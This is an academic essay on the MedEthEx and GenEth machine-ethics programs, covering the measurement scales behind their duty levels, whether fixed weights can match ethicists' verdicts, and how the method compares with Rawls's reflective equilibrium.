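The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinction between kinds of scale in 1946. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because the runners in second and third place may finish one second apart or one minute apart. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

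MedEthEx subtracts one duty level from another, which makes sense only on an interval scale. It treats the difference between +2 and 0 as equal to the difference between +1 and –1. For nonmaleficence, this means that going from making no difference to preventing severe harm is as large an improvement as going from causing some harm to preventing some. The team defines the levels in words, and those definitions establish only that severe harm is worse than some harm.

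Each clause in MedEthEx compares the differential on a duty with a threshold for that duty. The program does not add levels from different duties, so a 2 on nonmaleficence does not have to equal a 2 on autonomy. If the team multiplied every nonmaleficence level and threshold by ten, the advice would stay the same. The trade-offs between duties are in the thresholds, which the program derives from the ethicists' verdicts.

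Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 stockholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score –10,001 to rule out the false testimony. If there is only one stockholder, –2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

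This is a strong objection to adding up levels, but it doesn't apply to the learned clauses. If respecting the manager's autonomy scores +2 and violating it scores –2, the differential is 4, and the clause learned from the religious refusal supports leaving her alone however large the benefit is. The program has a different problem when many people are affected. Each duty level takes their number into account but stops at +2, so a benefit to 10,000 people may score no higher than a large benefit to one.

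Hooker and Kim prefer not to treat autonomy as a quantity. They hold that an action violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with that person's plan, and plans have conditions. If a man plans to cross the street as soon as no cars are coming, pulling him out of the path of a car he has not noticed does not interfere with his plan. A patient who refuses a drug only because she wrongly believes it is unsafe seems to be in a similar position. This approach removes the need for a scale of autonomy, but a doctor would still have to judge how much harm or lost benefit justifies another conversation.

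In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the philosophers Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock discuss the more general worry that moral values cannot be numbers. They imagine that John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George is offended, and a larger sum would not help. Lucas and Comstock raise this as an objection to their own utilitarian machine, and they reply that every attempt at machine ethics has to put numbers on values. They also suspect that doing so is no harder than rating pain from 1 to 10 for a doctor. Patients find the question confusing at first but usually settle on a number or a range, such as "between 4 and 6".

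The comparison with pain ratings supports less than MedEthEx needs. Pain ratings show that people can put their experiences in order, but MedEthEx subtracts one rating from another, which requires the steps on the scale to be equal. A patient who reports a 6 is in more pain than when she reported a 4, but nobody knows whether going from 6 to 4 is as much relief as going from 4 to 2.

### Whether fixed weights can match the verdicts

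Anderson and colleagues claim that linear weights are not expressive enough, and their four training cases provide a test. Let the weights be *n* for nonmaleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. If the right action comes first, the weighted sum of the differentials has to be positive:

| Training case | Differentials (nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy) | Condition on the sum | Simplified |
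|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | (–4, –4, 3) | 3*a* – 4*n* – 4*b* > 0 | *n* + *b* < 0.75*a* |
| Rumour | (0, –2, 2) | 2*a* – 2*b* > 0 | *b* < *a* |
| Chemotherapy | (2, 2, –2) | 2*n* + 2*b* – 2*a* > 0 | *n* + *b* > *a* |
| Facial growth | (0, 4, –2) | 4*b* – 2*a* > 0 | *b* > 0.5*a* |

The rumour and facial growth cases require *b* to lie between half of *a* and *a*, which is possible only if *a* is positive. But if *a* is positive, *n* + *b* cannot be both less than three quarters of *a* and greater than *a*. No fixed weights, even negative ones, reproduce all four verdicts, so the claim is correct on the team's scale.

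The autonomy scale causes the problem. Between the chemotherapy case and the religious refusal, the differentials for harm and benefit double from 2 to 4, while the autonomy differential rises only from 2 to 3. The scale adds just one point for full autonomy, even though the ethicists treat it as decisive.

Suppose accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2. The autonomy differential would then be 9 when the decision is fully autonomous and still 2 when it is not. Weights of 1.25 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy now work. The table gives the combined weight of harm and benefit in favour of trying again:

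| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Some harm** | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| **Severe harm** | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |

If the decision is fully autonomous, the doctor should accept the refusal whenever this total is below 9, which it always is. If the decision is not fully autonomous, the doctor should accept the refusal only if the total is below 2, which is true of just the first two entries in the top row. The learned principle gives the same verdicts, 11 for accepting and seven for trying again.

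The value need not be +8. The smallest whole number that works for all 18 cases is +6, and +4 is enough for the four training cases. Changing only the levels for harm and benefit, however unevenly, would not work for all 18, because some harm and a significant benefit must each outweigh an autonomy differential of 2 on their own. Together they would then outweigh a differential of 4, and therefore also the 3 that the team's scale allows for a fully autonomous refusal.

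If the autonomy scale is only ordinal, +8 is as good a label as +2, since it keeps the levels in the same order. The team gave no evidence that the steps between levels are equal, so they had no grounds for ruling out +8. Their claim is true of fixed weights applied to their own numbers, but it does not show that the duties themselves cannot be weighted.

### Whether changing the numbers is cheating

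*A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) defends a move related to choosing a level because it makes the sum come out right, a choice that may look like cheating. Tucker compares moral reasoning to a balance, with reasons for an action in one pan and reasons against it in the other. The weights in each pan add up, but a reason's weight can depend on its context. In one of his examples, a benefit to either Bert or Ernie has a weight of 10 when only one of them can benefit, but the two benefits together have a weight of 18. Tucker argues that this apparent counterexample to addition is consistent with it, because each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9.

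A similar adjustment fits the refusal cases without changing the team's levels. It gives harm and benefit weights of 1.25 and 0.75 when the decision is not fully autonomous, and a quarter of those weights when it is. In a fully autonomous refusal, harm and benefit together contribute at most 2, compared with autonomy's 3, and all 18 verdicts are correct. The adjustment also makes some moral sense, because a doctor arguably has less reason to press a treatment on someone who has understood it and declined.

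The philosopher Dalia Drai worries that such adjustments could save addition from any counterexample. Tucker replies that we can legitimately infer weights from verdicts, much as scientists infer the behavior of electrons from what they observe. But an adjustment has to apply across a wide range of cases, and implausible consequences in any of them count against it.

By this standard, a higher score for full autonomy does fairly well, since one change settles nine cases. But anyone who proposes it has already seen the verdicts, and this dilemma has no further cases to test it on. The weights' fit is therefore weak evidence that ethicists weigh duties in this way, though it is enough to answer the claim that they could not be doing so.

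### When suitable scores exist

Conjoint measurement is the theory of when such scores exist. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, and John Tukey, a statistician, set it out in 1964. The theory starts from non-numerical judgments about combinations of factors and gives conditions under which every level of each factor can be assigned a score so that adding the scores reproduces the judgments.

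One of its main conditions is independence, which means that the comparison between two levels of harm and benefit must not flip when the patient's autonomy changes. Suppose ethicists thought that when a decision was less than fully autonomous, some harm justified another attempt but a significant benefit did not, and thought the reverse when the decision was fully autonomous. The harm would then need a higher score than the benefit in one case and a lower score in the other, so no scale could fit their judgments.

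This cannot happen with a patient's refusal as long as the doctor should accept every fully autonomous refusal. A high enough score for full autonomy reproduces the verdicts in those nine cases. In the other nine, each level of harm has a smallest benefit that justifies another attempt, if any benefit does. Under dominance, greater harm can lower that minimum but never raise it. Scores that reproduce such a pattern always exist, including for the rival principles that fit the same training cases. The team therefore chose a dilemma that could not have shown that weights are inadequate on every scale.

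Conjoint measurement could in principle answer the doubts about equal steps and comparability. If the judgments meet the theory's conditions and the factors vary finely enough, only one set of scores fits, apart from the choice of zero points and a shared unit. Eighteen coarse verdicts are far too few. With full autonomy at +8 and an autonomy weight of 1, weights of 1.05 for nonmaleficence and 0.95 for beneficence reproduce all 18 verdicts, and so do weights of 1.7 and 0.51. Harm counts slightly more than benefit with the first pair and more than three times as much with the second.

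Rules can still express some relations that weights cannot. Whether these are an advantage is less clear. The team had left open whether the relations between duties are transitive, meaning that if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. The learned clauses are not transitive. In a constructed example, a patient's refusal is fully autonomous and will lead to severe harm, and the doctor has a third option, a compromise that the patient would tolerate:

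| Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | –2 | 0 | +2 |
| Compromise | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Try Again | +2 | 0 | –1 |

The religious refusal clause makes Accept supersede Try Again. The chemotherapy clause makes Try Again supersede Compromise, and Compromise supersede Accept. Each comparison has only one winner, but no option supersedes both of the others, so the program could not recommend any of them. A weighted sum cannot produce this cycle, because the totals always have an order. Learned clauses do not guarantee a transitive ranking of actions, although by 2014 Anderson and Anderson's paper on GenEth described a principle as something that can define one.

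### Moving the principle to another setting

Within the 18 cases, the spacing of the levels does not affect the learned rule's verdicts. A nonmaleficence differential of 2 always means that the treatment would prevent some harm, and 4 always means that it would prevent severe harm, so the numbers only mark an order. If severe harm scored 10 instead of 2, the differential would be 20 instead of 4, and the program would learn clauses that give the same 18 verdicts. Scoring full autonomy +8 would also change nothing, because the differential would be 9 and the religious refusal clause requires at least 3. This is a better argument for rules than the one about expressiveness, because the rules give the same advice on a scale where fixed weights fail as on one where they succeed.

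The spacing begins to matter when the levels can vary more finely, as they do in EthEl. This medication-reminder program uses the principle from MedEthEx and the same three duties. In the robot version that Anderson and Anderson describe, an overseer such as a doctor enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could cause (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours until that harm occurs, then the same two facts about the benefit. The system raises and lowers the duty levels as time passes.

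Suppose a missed dose will cause considerable harm after four hours, no benefit is at stake, and autonomy favours leaving the patient alone by 2. If the harm level rises at a steady rate, the nonmaleficence differential in favour of a reminder grows by 1 every hour. Once it exceeds 1, only reminding supersedes, so the reminder comes after about an hour. If the harm level instead grows with the square of the time, the differential takes two hours to reach 1. The two versions use the same ethicists' verdicts and differ only in how they convert hours into levels.

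The threshold of 1 is uncertain, and no ethicist chose it. When a patient refuses treatment, the nonmaleficence differential jumps from 0 to 2, so a threshold of 0.1 or 2 in the chemotherapy clause, with a matching change to the rumour clause, would have given the same 18 verdicts in MedEthEx. Here, though, the threshold determines when the patient gets a reminder. With steady growth over four hours, a threshold of 0.1 would trigger the reminder after six minutes, and a threshold of 2 after two hours.

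How the levels are combined also matters. Lucas and Comstock explain EthEl's decisions by adding up the levels. In their example, a reminder eventually scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and –1 on autonomy, and the system issues it. But they score leaving the patient alone at +2 on autonomy, which gives the reminder an autonomy differential of –3. None of the clauses that MedEthEx learned allows so large a loss of autonomy, so with those levels they would never support a reminder, no matter how much harm the patient faced.

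### Wider ranges and new duties

The Andersons reply that the number of levels, five, is open to revision. In their view, there should be as many levels as it takes to distinguish cases that differ ethically, and if no number is enough, the list of duties may be missing one. They built this into GenEth, which starts with no features, duties or ranges for a domain and acquires them in a dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have identical profiles but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to supply either a feature present in only one case or a wider range for a feature both cases share.

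This would have been useful for the chemotherapy case, in which the lost months of life count as both a harm and a lost benefit. Tucker warns against such overlaps when reasons are added together. For example, causing pain and causing severe pain are both reasons not to shoot someone, but counting both in full counts the same pain twice. If the team had scored the lost months only as "some" benefit, the differentials for trying again would have been (0, 2, –2). The wrong action in the rumour case has the same differentials, so neither weights nor rules could have matched both verdicts. Under GenEth's procedure, the ethicist would have had to explain the difference, perhaps by deciding that a few months of life are a greater benefit than relief from the symptoms of a virus.

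The reply therefore deals well with the number of levels, because a scale that is too coarse can produce a contradiction that someone has to resolve. It deals much less well with the spacing between levels, because GenEth checks for identical profiles with opposite verdicts, and badly spaced levels need not produce any. In one of its driving cases, a driver alone in a car is about to hit a bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind. When this case arrives, the ethicist widens the range for preventing imminent harm from between –1 and 1 to between –2 and 2, and taking control gets a score of +2. In another case, the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake, yet taking control gets only +1.

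These scores may be justified, since the driver still has a little time to avoid the person. But they look odd side by side, and nothing in the procedure would alert the ethicist to this. The car should take control in both cases, and both easily satisfy the clause that Anderson and Anderson later report from the six driving cases, which requires a differential of only 1 on preventing harm. A mistake in the levels can go unnoticed as long as it does not change a verdict in the training set, and then affect a new case in which the difference matters.

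GenEth also relies on the ethicist for more than its description suggests. It is supposed to infer a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and to minimise a feature that is absent from the better action or present in the worse one. In one driving case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the car should not take control. The better action breaks the speed limit and the worse one keeps to it, so the stated rule would produce a duty to minimise keeping to the limit. Anderson and Anderson record a duty to maximise it, which is clearly what they want. In any real dilemma, the better action sacrifices some duty. A single verdict is therefore not enough to determine whether each feature should be maximised or minimised, and the ethicist presumably has to know this already.

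The dialogue does make these judgments visible. According to Anderson and Anderson, when ethicists disagree, GenEth shows whether they see different features in a case, give those features different degrees, or weigh them differently. A person can then dispute a particular number, which is harder when the number is hidden in an overall judgment. The clauses set a separate threshold for each duty, so a 2 on one duty doesn't have to be comparable with a 2 on another. This approach is sound where ethicists have judged cases close to the threshold, but in EthEl's example the threshold falls in a gap between the cases they judged.

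## Whether the method is reflective equilibrium

In MedEthEx, people supply the verdicts, the duty levels and the list of duties, and the program finds a rule that fits them. In a 2009 article in Philosophy Now, the Andersons say that the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium" approach inspired their solution to the problem of conflicting duties, and they cite his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. As they describe it, a person generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and repeats this until the principle agrees with intuition. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues also claimed that their result lends credence to Rawls's method.

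The 1951 paper does not use the words "reflective equilibrium", which Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls him "the namer of the method". The method in the 1951 paper is also different, because it mostly treats judgments about cases as data that principles have to fit, while in the later method either can be revised in light of the other.

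### Rawls's procedure of 1951

Rawls begins by defining whose moral judgments should count. A competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case, keeps an open mind, tries to allow for personal prejudices, and can imagine what each of the conflicting interests means to the person who has it. Rawls deliberately leaves moral principles out of this definition. If competence required accepting a principle, competent judges' agreement could not count in favour of it.

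Not every judgment by such a person is a "considered" one. Rawls sets seven conditions:

- the judge will not suffer for the decision;
- the judge does not stand to gain from it;
- the case is an actual conflict of interests and preferably not an especially difficult one;
- the judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to be heard;
- the judge feels certain;
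- competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way;
- the judge did not reach the decision by consciously applying ethical principles.

The philosopher then looks for an "explication" of these judgments, which is a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them case by case would reach the same judgments. The principles must make sense in ordinary language, and there should be as few as possible. An explication fails only if it gives no answer, or a conflicting one, in a case that competent judges have decided. This test is very close to the requirement in inductive logic programming that a rule be complete and consistent.

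Fitting the judgments is only the first of Rawls's four tests of a principle. Competent judges must also be inclined to accept the principle after open discussion. It must settle existing disputes and new hard cases in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable. Finally, it must lead them to give up some of the considered judgments that conflict with it. In Rawls's example, people often blame others for traits they could not have changed by choice, but often withdraw the blame when someone points out the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits. Rawls later made this kind of revision central to reflective equilibrium.

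### The narrow and wide forms

According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is to adjust principles and judgments to each other in light of relevant arguments and theories. The judgments can be about single cases or highly general, and even the firmest are only "provisional fixed points". Rawls compared two forms of the method, a distinction that *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* finds implicit in *A Theory of Justice* and explicit in his later essay "The Independence of Moral Theory".

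In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly, to remove irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields like psychology and economics. Any judgment may then change, even radically. Rawls endorsed the wide form but doubted that anyone could complete it.

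The philosopher Norman Daniels added an independence constraint. A background theory gives a principle extra support only if the theory rests partly on something other than the judgments that the principle already fits. Ross's view that harming is worse than not helping can therefore support the Andersons' learned principle only to the extent that it rests on other cases, such as killing one person to save five, and not on the same verdicts about refusals of treatment.

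### MedEthEx compared with Rawls step by step

| Step | MedEthEx |
|---|---|
| Select competent judges | The team relies on professional ethicists |
| Keep only considered judgments | The team chooses clear cases; the program has no filter |
| Find principles that reproduce the judgments | The program does this |
| Try the principles on further cases | The team compares the advice with their own verdicts |
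| Ask competent judges to discuss the principles | Not part of the training |
| Let a principle overturn a judgment | The program cannot do this |
| Bring in rival principles and background theories | The program cannot do this |

The method least resembles reflective equilibrium in the judgments it starts from. The training cases are short invented stories, with no real patient who could state his side, and in 1951 Rawls excluded hypothetical cases. Buchanan and Brock, who supplied some of the verdicts, were defending a theory of competence, so they may well have judged cases partly by applying it. The team also assumed that other ethicists agreed, whereas Rawls wanted evidence of agreement. These differences don't make the verdicts wrong. Rawls later dropped the restriction to actual cases, and philosophers who use his method constantly rely on invented ones.

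Rawls and the Andersons also differ about who is a competent judge. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons write that ordinary people "are not likely to be the best judges" in ethical dilemmas. Rawls thought that a person of normal intelligence could have moral insight. On his account, professional ethicists have no special standing, although the habit of examining both sides of a question would help anyone qualify as a competent judge.

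The match is much better at the third step. The learned principle reproduces every verdict it should, and it can be stated in one English sentence that a doctor can read. It is less economical if one counts clauses, since the program needed a separate clause for each of its four training cases, and Rawls saw no gain in having a principle for every case or class of cases. But the four clauses also decide the other 14 cases, and the English version reduces them to a single condition for trying again.

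Rawls wrote that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery" for principles and that finding a successful explication would take ingenuity. MedEthEx finds such an explication mechanically, but much of the ingenuity had already gone into choosing three duties and defining their levels. Without these, the program has nothing to search through.

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes reflective equilibrium as a state of a person's beliefs from the method for reaching it. MedEthEx ends in something like that state, because its principle and the 18 verdicts agree, but it gets there by changing only the principle.

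### Whether the trainer supplies the missing half

Suppose an ethicist enters Try Again for the cancer patient who is convinced he is free of the disease, and Accept for the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear. Neither decision is fully autonomous, and the second man stands to suffer more harm and lose more benefit. In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, the cancer case gives the positive example (2, 2, –2), and the antibiotic case gives the negative example (4, 4, –2). The clauses contain only lower bounds, so any clause that covers the first triple also covers the second, and no complete and consistent rule exists.

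The ethicist could resolve this by withdrawing one of the verdicts. She might instead decide that the man's fear is really a settled conviction, which would raise the autonomy level for accepting to +2 and give the case the same profile as the religious refusal. Or she might realise that she had been assuming the doctor had promised not to raise the subject again, in which case the list of duties needs to include fidelity. The program cannot make any of these changes, because it can alter only its clauses.

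The Andersons expect people to do this work, as the ethicist does in GenEth. They take the same view in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight researchers answer critics of machines that make moral decisions. The Andersons write there that contradictions "must be resolved in the learning process" and that having to examine inconsistencies will benefit ethics. Erica Neely, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, doubts that every contradiction can be resolved, because every ethical theory has limits.

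A trainer and a program together could therefore do much of the work of narrow reflective equilibrium, with the program finding conflicts and the trainer deciding what to change. But the program finds only conflicts between verdicts. Suppose a patient refuses a drug because of a false rumour, the drug would prevent severe harm without otherwise improving his life, and a tired ethicist enters Accept by mistake. This is one of the two cases the original training left open, so the verdict contradicts no earlier one. The program would tighten the chemotherapy clause, add a fifth clause, and from then on also advise accepting a refusal when the harm was milder.

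In Rawls's example about blame, people see the rule next to their judgment and find the rule more convincing. The ethicist can't make this comparison if the program changes the rule as soon as she enters her verdict. It would help if, before learning from a verdict, the program showed her the principle it contradicts and asked which of the two she wants to keep. This would be a small change to the interface.

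### Whether the result lends credence to Rawls's method

A successful result supports a method only if the method could have failed. Here, a complete and consistent set of clauses exists for any verdicts that respect dominance, because each positive example can have its own clause. This covers 155 of the 262,144 possible ways to answer the 18 cases.

One of the 155 is highly paternalistic. It has the doctor try again whenever the treatment would do any good, however carefully the patient has thought about refusing. Doctors of an earlier generation might have agreed on these answers, and the program could have turned them into an equally tidy principle. The team's result therefore shows that their verdicts are consistent, which is worth knowing, but not that the verdicts are right or that this method finds correct principles.

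By Rawls's 1951 standard, the team produced a satisfactory explication of a small set of judgments. Rawls would not have dismissed this, since he expected ethics to advance "piece by piece". His other three tests would provide better evidence for his method if ethicists accepted the learned principle after debating it, used it to settle a refusal they had found difficult, or changed a verdict because of it. The 2014 test of GenEth provided no such evidence, because it compared only choices of action.

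### What a full implementation would need

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model in which judgments can change too. The model represents an agent's view as a set of commitments (sentences the agent accepts) and a theory (a set of principles). It picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for the current theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes anything.

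"Best" here means the highest weighted sum of three scores. Account measures how well the theory and the commitments agree. Systematicity is higher when a theory implies a lot from few principles. Faithfulness measures how many of the initial commitments survive. In the main examples, the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

In one example, the agent starts with four commitments, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅, which conflict because *s*₂ implies that *s*₄ is false. Another sentence, *s*₁, implies *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅. The model adopts *s*₁ as its only principle, keeps the three commitments that follow from it, and drops *s*₂. MedEthEx has no step that corresponds to dropping *s*₂.

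The process always stops, though sometimes short of the best available state. Beisbart and colleagues started it from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and it reached a state with the highest possible score 95 per cent of the time. In three quarters of those states, the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean later ran the model and its variants over a much broader range of weights and starting points.

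The tired ethicist's mistake shows how this approach would apply to MedEthEx. The principle needs five clauses if her verdict stands, but only four if she withdraws it. A program that scored both possibilities would recommend withdrawing the verdict whenever the penalty for doing so was smaller than the penalty for an extra clause. MedEthEx in effect makes the penalty for withdrawing a verdict infinite.

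The team had rejected fixed weights between duties, but a program of this kind needs weights between simplicity and agreement with the verdicts. The cases do not determine these weights, so someone has to set them. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, vary with the topic, or are up to the person using it. A trainer might reasonably want to make a verdict harder to override if she feels sure of it, and they say that the model could easily include such differences.

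Their model is limited too. It covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, with at most a fixed background theory as a constraint, and it requires all the relevant sentences from the start. It could drop a verdict, but it could not detect that fidelity was missing from the list of duties. GenEth can extend its list because it prompts a person for input.

Work on language models has taken up both problems. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a process in which judgments, principles and background theories can all be revised. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) objects that earlier formal models used very simple sets of beliefs and usually involved no learning. It offers a version that learns, with algorithms for language models, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy. But when a patient refuses treatment, we can measure the accuracy of a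 decision only against the kind of judgment that is in question.

A more basic doubt about any such program is that optimisation looks for the best solution to an objective someone has already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium requires substantive revision of the principles and judgments themselves (*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, 2026). People normally change a verdict for a reason, such as noticing that they had confused depression with a settled outlook. A score can indicate that a verdict fits badly, but it does not provide that reason. The most useful addition to MedEthEx would probably be a display of several principles that fit the verdicts so far, along with the cases where those principles give different verdicts. An ethicist could work through all 18 cases in an afternoon.

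### Whether ethicists judge better than other people

Even a program that could revise everything would have to start from somebody's judgments. Hooker and Kim accept that intuition may be part of ethical reasoning, but they object that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant details can change it. They also find it odd to rely on human intuition in machine ethics when one reason for building autonomous cars is to avoid human error.

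They add that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. They concede in a footnote that their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite compared ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, repeat the claim, cite five more studies, and conclude that ethicists' judgments are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's.

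According to Hooker and Kim, the Andersons believe that ethicists gain expertise from years of careful reflection on moral questions. In the 2019 paper they also argue that evolution has disposed people to favour themselves and their own group, and that a machine need not inherit this bias. They propose to teach the machine from cases in which applied ethicists agree on both the relevant features and the right action. They expect people to be more impartial when they consider how machines should treat us, much as they would be behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

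This is a good answer to the worry about self-interest, since an ethicist who judges a stranger's refusal of treatment has nothing to gain, as Rawls required in 1951. It does not address the other irrelevant influences, because a disinterested person may still answer differently if the wording of a case changes. Clear cases probably reduce this problem. The encoding also helps, because once MedEthEx has a profile, the patient's name or the order of the story can no longer affect its advice. Such details can still affect the verdicts and levels that people enter, and asking about the same case twice in different words would be an easy way to check for this.

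### From what experts believe to what is right

An action is not right just because people believe it is. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* calls the inference from belief to rightness a naturalistic fallacy, and considers the Andersons' approach one of the better attempts to avoid it. On one reading, they treat ethicists as reliable indicators of what is right. But confirming that ethicists are reliable would require independent principles, which could simply be programmed instead. On another reading, they accept Ross's theory that rightness is a non-natural property, which people can discern by careful reflection. The paper objects that this property is mysterious and that the theory is hard to apply when thoughtful experts disagree. In 2021 Kim and colleagues put the objection more sharply, arguing that learning principles from judgments is viciously circular when one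 needs principles to evaluate the judgments.

Reflective equilibrium is a standard answer to objections of this kind. On the most common interpretation, moral principles and judgments support each other rather than resting on a foundation, and either can expose a mistake in the other. In 1951, Rawls compared this to how people justify rules for weighing evidence by checking them against particular judgments about what the evidence makes credible.

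Only part of this answer applies to MedEthEx. Verdicts and principle have to support each other, but in the program the verdicts support the principle and not the reverse. The charge of circularity is therefore stronger against the program alone than against an ethicist who uses it and is prepared to change her verdicts.

Kim and colleagues face a related difficulty. They would start from principles such as generalisation, which requires that a person's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. They explain briefly why these principles are reasonable but do not defend their choice in detail. A full defence would probably have to appeal at some point to what people find plausible on reflection, even if they were reflecting on principles instead of cases.

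The philosopher Howard Nye recommends this in his chapter of *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015). He argues that intuitions about cases may suggest or clarify a principle but should never be enough to refute it. He imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about who may be enslaved consistently depend on race. Considering more cases might never correct him, but he might change his mind if someone asked him directly whether skin colour and ancestry could matter in themselves. If race were among its inputs, a program like MedEthEx would easily learn the slaveholder's rule.

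The learned principle might well pass Nye's test, since it seems plausible in itself that a doctor should talk again with a patient whose refusal rests on a mistake and will cause preventable harm. The training cases would then help find the principle but would not justify it. Nye believes Ross worked this way. If so, MedEthEx departs from Ross, who inspired it, whenever it changes a principle to fit a verdict. But MedEthEx learns how to rank the duties, and Ross left that to judgment in each case, regarding only the duties themselves as self-evident.

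### One duty in place of several

Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock think the Andersons beg the question about "needed exceptions". Their paper *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes an imagined alternative program, HedonMed, which looks for actions that bring about enough welfare. When it lacks time or information, it uses rules of thumb much like Ross's duties. HedonMed would respect patients' autonomy because a sense of control is important to a good life, but on rare occasions it would override that autonomy for the sake of welfare.

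Lucas and Comstock admit that HedonMed would also begin with experts' intuitions, and ask where else one could begin. They expect it to move away from those intuitions as it gathers information. They think its decisions are justified if its calculations are correct, even if ethicists disagree with them.

This would let a theory overturn verdicts, which MedEthEx cannot do. But HedonMed is one-sided in the opposite way. If it recommended something nearly every ethicist found appalling, their reaction would count only as a practical reason to hold back, because doctors might stop using the program, and not as evidence against its theory. The Andersons can also reply that their method assumes that some verdicts are more certain than the theory that there is only one duty, not that every exception is justified. Many people would accept that assumption.

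Lucas and Comstock are less convincing when they describe the Andersons' procedure. They say that it assesses conflicting duties against ethical theories and background scientific knowledge, which would make it wide reflective equilibrium. MedEthEx includes no such assessment. They also call prima facie duties "unchanging and over-riding absolute duties", although Ross's point was that another duty can override any of them.

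### When ethicists disagree

The Andersons' method depends on agreement, and they give three replies to the worry that there may be too little of it. They argue that people who deny that moral questions have correct answers focus on unresolved issues, such as abortion, and overlook points of consensus, such as that slavery is wrong. They also expect that breaking a dilemma down into features and degrees will either resolve a dispute or show exactly what it is about. Finally, they would not let machines act on their own where ethicists disagree.

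The example of slavery also counts against them, since a poll of educated people might once have endorsed it. The Andersons do regard completeness as a goal for ethics, and they want a framework that people can update as they settle contentious issues. Updating works well for questions that were open, but it is harder to see what would prompt an update where the experts agree and are wrong, because every new verdict would confirm the old principle.

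Hooker and Kim's objection to the third reply is that a machine may have to choose anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons' 2019 position largely meets this objection. They would decide in advance to keep autonomous machines out of any domain where the machines might face dilemmas without a consensus. They also point out that not every dilemma is a matter of life and death. In an example from their critics, an elderly person asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons suggest that if the person's doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine.

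Their rule still needs a definition of consensus. In the 2014 test of GenEth, the five ethicists were unanimous on 17 of the 28 questions and split three to two on six. Rawls would probably not have counted the answers to those six as considered judgments, since he saw no reason for confidence in a judgment that competent people disagree about. A designer who required unanimity would have to exclude 11 of the 28 situations, and a robot cannot easily avoid particular situations in a domain where it already works.

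Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist who built programs that compare ethical cases, wanted programs to bring relevant cases and principles to a person's attention and leave the decision to that person. MedEthEx is closer to this position than the Andersons' later robots, because the doctor remains free to ignore its advice. But that advice is still a verdict on which action is right, and a busy doctor may follow it without reconsidering. The Andersons reply that engineers are already developing machines that act on their own in ethically significant ways, and that these machines will have no ethical constraints if they aren't given ethical principles. That is a good reason to give such machines principles, but it applies much less to an advisory program, which could give its user the relevant cases and the arguments on both sides without a verdict.

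## Other ways of learning from judged cases

Besides programs that learn logical clauses, researchers have used judged cases to build decision trees, neural networks, rankings of reasons and sets of numerical weights. Each method generalizes from the cases differently, so two programs that agree on every training case can still give different advice on a new one.

### Trees and rules

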